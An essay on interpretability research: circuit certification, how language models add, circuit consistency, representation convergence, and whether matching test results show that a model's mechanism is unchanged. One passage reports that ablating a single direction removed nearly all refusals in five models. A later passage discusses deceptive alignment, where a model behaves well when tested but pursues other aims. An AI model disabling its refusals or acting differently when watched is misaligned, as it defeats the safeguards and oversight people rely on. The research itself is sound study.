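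Researchers often take a shortcut and judge a circuit by its average success on a batch of prompts. He, Wu and colleagues tested this shortcut on claims that were false by half a percentage point. It led to accepting the false claim 38% of the time with 100 prompts and 16% of the time with 2,000. This happens partly because the researcher tries many sets of heads and reports the best, which may have scored well by chance. Their certificates produced no such errors in 3,600 trials.

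### Audits of larger models

In the earlier experiments, He, Wu and colleagues could check their certificates against exact answers. They then audited seven language models with 0.4 to 7.6 billion parameters, for which no exact answers exist. The tasks were the one about the drink, recalling a country's capital, and answering multiple-choice questions. For each model, a search proposed small sets of attention heads, and a pilot study estimated how well they worked. The researchers recorded each claim and its predicted cost before testing the claim on new prompts.

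An audit of 223 claims certified 220 of them, using between 32 and about 45,000 interventions per claim. The number of interventions fell within the predicted range for 89% of the claims. These results show that the method works at this scale and that researchers can plan for the number of interventions it needs. The claims in the pilot had already been selected as likely to be true, so the high success rate doesn't mean that most published claims about circuits are correct.

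The claims had the form "at most k heads are enough", which can be proved by finding one set of k heads that works. Proving that no smaller set is enough takes many more interventions, because the researcher has to rule out every one. Testing all pairs of heads in a model took between 100,000 and about 300,000 interventions. Where He, Wu and colleagues could establish both bounds, they knew the exact circuit size for their threshold. Three models from the Qwen2.5 family recalled capitals with at least 99.9% accuracy, but the one with 1.5 billion parameters needed two heads, while the smaller and larger ones each needed three.

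They applied the same method to refusals. In five models, they used 120 to 200 interventions to certify that the model refuses fewer than 10% of harmful requests when one direction is removed from its activity. Removing the direction reduced refusals of harmful requests from 65–91% to at most 1.4%. Adding a direction of this kind made the models refuse at least 94.5% of harmless requests.

This is strong evidence that refusal depends on the direction, at least for prompts like those in the test. By the standard of Joshi and colleagues, it shows only that at least one such direction exists. It doesn't establish that the direction is the only mechanism of refusal or that it works the same way on new kinds of prompts. Other directions might have the same effect, and the result doesn't explain how the model decides that a request is harmful.

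## What do these cases imply for inferring mechanism from behavior in large models?

The audits of refusal relied on access to the models' internal activity, but most evaluations of large models record only the answers. The small networks suggest an argument against inferring a mechanism from such a record:

1. Two small networks can give the same answer to every question in a task and compute it in different ways.
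2. Two large models can do this as well.
3. Tests cover only a tiny part of the inputs that a large model can receive.
4. Therefore, a large model's test results don't entail any particular mechanism.
5. Large models with the same test results often have different mechanisms.
6. Therefore, test results are poor evidence of a large model's mechanism.

The small networks support the conclusion in step 4, which is about what is possible, much better than the conclusion in step 6, which is about what is likely.

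### Possible differences and likely ones

Models A and B establish step 1 if the pizza and the clock count as different algorithms. Anyone who regards them as versions of one algorithm can instead use the disc and the torus, or the sorting and counting programs that Sun and Toneva wrote into transformers.

A simple construction establishes step 2. We can add a different circuit for modular addition to each of two copies of a large model, connected so that it takes over whenever a prompt asks for such a sum. The copies then agree on every prompt but compute some of the answers differently. This shows that such pairs exist, but not that ordinary training would produce one.

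Step 3 follows from the number of possible prompts. Even a prompt of ten symbols from a vocabulary of 50,000 can take about 10⁴⁷ forms, so nobody can test more than a negligible share. Step 4 then follows because a single possible counterexample refutes a claim of entailment.

Step 5 is a claim about frequency, which the small-network studies don't establish. Researchers often created the variety on purpose. Zhong and colleagues varied the attention rate, and Behrens and colleagues varied the type of attention, so the share of networks with each algorithm partly reflects the settings they chose. The share also depends on which differences count as different algorithms, as the dispute over the clock and the pizza showed. Estimating the frequency for large models would require collecting many models with equal scores and working out how each gets its answers. Nobody seems to have done this,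 so the evidence for step 6 has to come from the few tasks that researchers have traced in language models.

### What 10,000 passed tests establish

Test results can still rule out a lot. If a model fails on a share q of some kind of input, the probability that it passes n independent tests is (1 − q)ⁿ. Setting this probability to 5% and solving for q gives roughly

q = 3/n

because the natural logarithm of 20 is about 3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 10,000 independent tests without a failure, we can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.03%. The same calculation works for disagreements between two models. If they give the same answer to 10,000 randomly chosen prompts, they probably disagree on fewer than 3 in 10,000 prompts of that kind.

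A rate of 0.03% still allows 300 failures in a million requests. The limit is also higher if the tests aren't independent. If the 10,000 prompts are 100 problems, each worded in 100 slightly different ways, they may provide little more evidence than 100 independent tests, for which the limit is 3%.

More seriously, the limit applies only to the kind of input in the sample. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) found that in the language model GPT-J, the main direction along which representations of numbers vary has a sharp break at 100, which suggests that the model represents three-digit numbers differently. However many sums of smaller numbers a tester tries, the rule of three gives no limit for the failure rate on larger ones.

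The difference between two kinds of input can also be hard to notice. In an example from Levine, a tool for proving inequalities passes its held-out tests because they reuse the forms and substitutions of the training problems. Mathematicians then find it unreliable in boundary cases, such as when a denominator is zero.

### How language models add

Several groups have studied how language models do arithmetic. Some of them examined the same models and still described the mechanism differently.

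Kantamneni and Tegmark tested three models with 6 to 8 billion parameters on all 10,000 sums of two whole numbers from 0 to 99. Llama-3.1-8B got 98.0% right, GPT-J 80.5% and Pythia-6.9B 77.2%. All three represented numbers in a shape close to a generalized helix, which combines a straight line that follows the size of the number with circles on which positions repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers.

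In GPT-J, a few attention heads copy the two helices to the last position in the prompt. Neuron layers 14 to 18 then build a helix for the sum, and layers 19 to 27 convert it into an answer. To test whether the model uses the helix, the researchers ran it on a prompt with the wrong first number and inserted activity that represented the right one. Recorded activity raised the logit of the correct answer by up to 8.34, and activity calculated from the fitted helix raised it by up to 7.21. Activity calculated from a polynomial curve fitted to the same data raised it by at most 3.09.

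Kantamneni and Tegmark call this procedure the clock algorithm, but they couldn't isolate the step that combines the two helices into one. They observed only the result of that step, waves in a + b. Pizza networks also produce such waves, so the evidence doesn't show which of the two algorithms the models use, if either. The researchers also warn that the clock may be one of several methods working together, and that models of other sizes may add differently.

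Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) also studied GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, along with two Llama 3 models, in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*. They found that about 200 neurons in each of the middle and later layers were enough for accurate arithmetic. In Llama3-8B, they matched 91% of these neurons to simple patterns, such as an even first number or a result between 150 and 180. For 226 − 68, several of these neurons each raise the logit of 158 a little, and together they make it the highest. Removing all the neurons for one pattern lowered accuracy on prompts that fit the pattern by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%. They conclude that the models use a "bag of heuristics" rather than a robust algorithm or memorized answers.

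The two papers may describe much the same mechanism at different levels of detail. A neuron that reads a circle with a period of 10 can respond to sums that end in a particular digit, and one that reads a circle with a period of 100 can respond to sums in a particular range. Nikankin and colleagues would count either response as a heuristic, although they regard periodic features as only part of the mechanism.

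In 2025, Anthropic traced a similar combination in its model Claude 3.5 Haiku. For 36 + 59, one pathway estimates that the sum is near 92. Another uses something like a memorized table to find that the sum of numbers ending in 6 and 9 ends in 5. Together they give 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had found the answer, it described the standard school method of carrying the one. A model's explanation of its reasoning is part of its behavior, and here it was wrong about the mechanism.

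In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B finds the month six months after August by treating August as 8, adding 6 to get 14, and converting 14 to February in later layers. Someone who had studied the small networks might have predicted that the model would move halfway around a circle instead, because it represents the months on a circle, which looks like the start of modular addition with p = 12.

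They showed this by moving activity from one prompt to another. When they moved activity from "6 + 8 =" into a question about months, the model answered February. When they moved activity from the question about August into a plain sum, it answered 14, or sometimes 114. Transfers from questions about months to plain sums gave the predicted number, or that number plus 100, in more than 60% of cases. This held even for questions with the same answer. When the answer was March, the plain sum gave 3 if the months question had added up to 3, and 15 if it had added up to 15.

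Calculations with months, weekdays, hours and plain numbers all depended on the same 28 neurons in layer 18. These neurons represent the sum on circles with periods such as 2, 5 and 10, which suit decimal numbers. The circles may not account for the whole computation, because Feucht and colleagues had to enlarge them tenfold to change the model's answers reliably.

Anyone reasoning from the small networks, or from the circle of months alone, would therefore have inferred the wrong algorithm for this model. The model's mistakes were a better clue. For intervals of up to one year, it got 82% of the month questions right, and most of its errors were on questions that pass the end of the year, such as two months after December. We would expect this pattern if the model has to convert sums above 12 in a separate step. When it got a month wrong, its internal sum was still right in 63% of the interventions.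 Behavior can therefore provide evidence about a mechanism, and a list of errors provides more of it than an accuracy score does.

### Consistency and specificity of circuits

Each of these studies describes how a model does one kind of task, but that description is useful for prediction only if the model uses the same parts each time. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) tested this in five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters, on six tasks that included addition, logic puzzles and science questions. For each of 1,000 examples per task, an automated search selected the most important 10% of the model's parts. The task's circuit consisted of the parts selected in at least half of the examples.

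A circuit is consistent if it covers most of what the search finds for each example. It is specific if removing it harms its own task more than removing other tasks' circuits does. The table shows both measures for two search methods, EAP-IG and RelP.

| Parts | Search method | Median share of an example's parts that belong to the task's circuit | Extra accuracy lost when removing the task's own circuit |
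|---|---|---|---|
| Attention heads and whole neuron layers | EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.7 points |
| Attention heads and whole neuron layers | RelP | 78.4% | 5.4 points |
| Single neurons | EAP-IG | 3.9% | 29.4 points |
| Single neurons | RelP | 4.5% | 26.8 points |

Circuits made of large parts were consistent across examples, but they were nearly as important for other tasks as for their own. In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 parts belonged to the circuits of all six tasks, and 14 of them were whole neuron layers. Circuits made of single neurons were much more specific to their task but changed from one example to the next.

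The circuits found depended more on the search method than on the task. On a scale where 0 means no shared parts and 1 means identical circuits, the two methods' circuits for the same task overlapped by 0.23, while the circuits that EAP-IG found for two different tasks overlapped by 0.56. A researcher who uses one method on an old model and the other on a new model could therefore wrongly conclude that the mechanism had changed.

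Some of this disagreement may come from weaknesses in the search. On Bayat Makou and colleagues' copying task, EAP-IG circuits recovered only 2% to 15% of the larger models' accuracy, while circuits of the same size from ACDC, the existing search method they used for their main results, recovered 79% to 99%. In their smaller experiment on subject–verb agreement, the circuits again differed but generally worked for both rare and common words, so the finding isn't limited to copying.

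Bayat Makou and colleagues show that different circuits are weak evidence of different mechanisms, and Li and Subramani show that overlapping circuits are weak evidence of a shared mechanism, because the shared parts may be ones that every task needs. Neither result helps much with step 5, since a list of parts doesn't show whether two models use the same algorithm.

### Can broad testing rule out memorization?

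One objection to the argument is that large models' tests are far too varied to pass by memorizing alone. This is correct for many tasks. At the storage rate that Song and Ye estimated for small transformers, a model with 8 billion parameters could store about 6 billion bits. A complete table of the sums of two numbers below 1,000 would easily fit, since it takes up only about 11 million bits. But there are about 8 × 10¹⁹ pairs of ten-digit numbers, and no model could store all their sums. If a model gets a large random sample of them right, it must be calculating.

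Broad testing rules out a lookup table, but it doesn't distinguish among mechanisms that calculate the answer. The clock and pizza algorithms both succeed on held-out pairs, and a bag of heuristics can be right on sums that never appeared in training. The fake-grokked networks passed one test on unseen questions without the circuit that researchers expected.

### Do larger models become more alike?

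Another objection is that small networks may be a poor guide because training pushes large models towards the same solution. In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which is that models develop more similar representations as they become more capable. If their mechanisms also converge, step 5 could be false for the best models even though it is true for small ones.

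There is good evidence that language models converge in how they represent numbers. Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Convergent Evolution*, found strong waves with periods of 2, 5 and 10 in the number embeddings of every language model they examined. But the same waves appear in a plain count of how often each number occurs in the training text, so the waves alone don't show that a model can use them.

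To test this, Fu and colleagues trained several types of network with about 300 million parameters on the same text, then trained a simple classifier to read a number's last digit from its embedding. They scored the classifier from 0 for guessing to 100 for perfect. A transformer scored 85. An LSTM, an older type of network, scored no better than guessing. Its wave with a period of 10 was stronger than the transformer's, but other variation in the embeddings obscured it. When all the conditions were right, the classifiers were nearly perfect for remainders after division by 2, 5 and 10 in models with 124 million to 671 billion parameters.

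For representations in general, some of the apparent convergence comes from how researchers measure it. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that common similarity scores rise with model size even when there is no real similarity. For example, two unrelated sets of 1,000 random features, compared on 1,000 inputs, have an expected score of about 0.5 instead of 0 on CKA, the measure that Mutlu used. Depth also raises scores, because researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match, so more layers give more chances of a high score by luck.

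Gröger and colleagues corrected for both effects by shuffling the inputs of one model, which destroys any real correspondence, and measuring the similarity scores that remained. After the correction, the trend towards greater overall similarity largely disappeared. The models still tended to agree on which inputs are close neighbors, but not on how far apart they are. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) also reports that performance is linked to similarity only under a measure based on neighbors. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) cautions that the neighbor measures and the overall measures differ in what they compare as well as in scale.

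*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that similar internal structures wouldn't be enough to show that two models represent the same things. They wouldn't be enough to show that the models use the same algorithm either. In *Convergence Without Understanding*, Usama and Chang (2026) tried to distinguish similar structure from a shared algorithm by comparing 16 language models on 800 reasoning problems. They divided each model at the layer where a classifier could first predict whether its answer would be right. The average similarity between two models' representations, measured by CKA, was 0.875 before this layer and 0.274 after it. Usama and Chang conclude that the models share ways of processing a question but not ways of reasoning about it.

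This conclusion goes beyond the evidence. The models' accuracy ranged from 24.5% to 80.1%, so they didn't behave alike. Later layers also prepare words from each model's own vocabulary, which could lower the similarity score without any difference in reasoning. A high score is hard to interpret too, because networks with random weights scored higher (0.864) than trained ones (0.612).

One of their results does favor the objection. On mathematics problems, the models were more alike on easy problems (0.89) than on hard ones (0.76), the reverse of the pattern on science and general knowledge. Usama and Chang suggest that arithmetic allows only a few correct algorithms, so models that succeed have to resemble each other. They offer this explanation after the fact, and even with only a few correct algorithms, models can still differ, as they do on modular addition. Convergence makes step 5 less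 certain for large models, but nobody has shown that it removes the differences in their algorithms.

### Does a difference matter if the answers never change?

Someone who only wants correct answers might reasonably ignore a difference in mechanism that never changes the answers. If two calculators agree on every sum, their methods don't matter to an accountant. This case for ignoring mechanism is strongest for small tasks, where researchers can check every input.

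For a large model, a claim that something never happens is a guess based on a sample. People also change models after testing them, by removing neurons to save memory, training the model further, or adjusting its activity to influence its answers. Networks that give the same answers can respond very differently to such changes. *Grokking Can Be Steered* found that equally accurate networks took very different amounts of training to learn subtraction. Levine adds that two AI systems with the same inputs and outputs can differ in how easily people can understand them. That difference matters to anyone who wants to monitor a model's internals, even if its answers stay the same.

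### Is internal evidence any better?

The circuits that Li and Subramani found depended on the search method, and small networks can have several explanations that pass every test. A skeptic can therefore argue that looking inside a model replaces one uncertain inference with another, while test scores at least require no theory about what the parts do.

Evidence can be useful without identifying a single mechanism. Feucht and colleagues left many details of Llama's addition unexplained, and other accounts of the 28 neurons may fit equally well. But their interventions make it very unlikely that the model answers by moving around a circle of twelve months. An accuracy of 82% is compatible with that explanation. Uncertainty about circuits is a reason to make narrower claims and test them by intervention, rather than to treat test scores as evidence of a mechanism.

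### When a new model matches its predecessor

Suppose that researchers have studied a model closely. They know which internal direction controls its refusals, and they have predicted how it will behave in situations that nobody has tested. The developer then releases a new version that gets the same result as the old one on every test. Whether the earlier findings still hold depends on how surprising the match would be if the mechanism had changed. In terms of odds,

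odds of the same mechanism after the match = odds before the match × P(match if the mechanism is the same) / P(match if it is different)

A test of whether two models share a mechanism is useful when different mechanisms would probably give different results on it. Suppose we give an 80% chance to the mechanism being the same, and that models with the same mechanism always match. If models with different mechanisms would also match 90% of the time, a match raises the 80% only to 82%. If they would match only 10% of the time, a match raises it to 98%. Models A and B are an extreme case. All their answers would match however different their mechanisms were, so testing more answers would add nothing.

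Our reasons for thinking that two versions of a model share a mechanism therefore come mainly from what we knew before seeing their behavior match. Successive versions often have similar designs, training data and training methods, and models that share these tend to use similar mechanisms. He, Wu and colleagues found similar mechanisms in five models that differed only in their random seeds. According to a review by Bayat Makou and colleagues, Tigges and colleagues followed the circuit for the question about who receives the drink across much of training, in Pythia models with up to 2.8 billion parameters, and found that the algorithm remained stable even though individual components changed.

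Further training also seems to build on an existing mechanism in at least one case. Nikankin and colleagues examined Pythia-6.9B at intervals from step 23,000, the earliest checkpoint with good arithmetic, to the end of training at step 143,000. The final model's heuristics appeared gradually. At each earlier checkpoint, these same heuristics accounted for an average of 79% of all heuristics' contribution to accuracy. There was no sign of a sudden replacement like the one in grokking. These results make it reasonable to expect that most findings about a model still hold after some additional training.

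One reason for doubt is that a developer could easily change something between versions that affects how a model represents numbers, without expecting any effect on arithmetic. Fu and colleagues found that the training data, the model's design, the optimizer (the rule that updates the weights) and the way the model splits text into symbols all affected how it represents numbers. When they trained models on sums in which each number was a single symbol, the result depended on the optimizer.

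Li and Subramani tracked OLMo-2-1B through training and found that its circuits were most consistent within the first 32 billion symbols of text, then became less so. Bayat Makou and colleagues also cite a study by Mahaut and Franzon in which models produced similar repetitive text through different internal computations. The mechanism can also vary with model size within a single family. Qwen2.5 models of different sizes recalled capitals equally well using different numbers of attention heads.

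Small networks don't capture a further reason for doubt, which is that developers see the test results and train their models to improve them. If a new version was trained specifically to pass the old tests, a match is likely whatever mechanism it uses. Barez and colleagues raise a more serious possibility, deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well during training and testing but pursues other aims when it can. They argue that measures based only on behavior aren't robust to such failures. Such a model would match on the tests because its mechanism responds to being tested, so the match would be almost no evidence of safety.

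A small amount of further training gives little reason to expect that an updated model uses a new mechanism, while a change of design or optimizer gives more. In either case, a matching test score does not show whether the mechanism has changed, and the score is least informative when the developer has trained on similar tests.

Checking a known mechanism is usually easier than discovering it, so researchers don't have to start again with each version of a model. He, Wu and colleagues needed at most 200 interventions per model to certify that removing one direction nearly eliminated refusals. A developer could repeat this check on a new version before relying on the old result. If the check fails, the old result doesn't apply to the new version, even if both versions refuse exactly the same requests.

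Predicting how a model will handle untested inputs calls for a similar check. Suppose a successor to Llama-3.1-8B answers questions about months as accurately as the original on a test with intervals of up to 12 months. If it still adds first and then converts the sum to a month, we should expect more errors with an interval of 20 months, because the conversion is the weak step. If it has learned to move around the circle of months, a longer interval may not cause more errors. The existing test can't distinguish these possibilities, but a test with longer intervals might. It might also help to insert the activity from "6 + 8 =" into a question about months and see whether the model still answers February.
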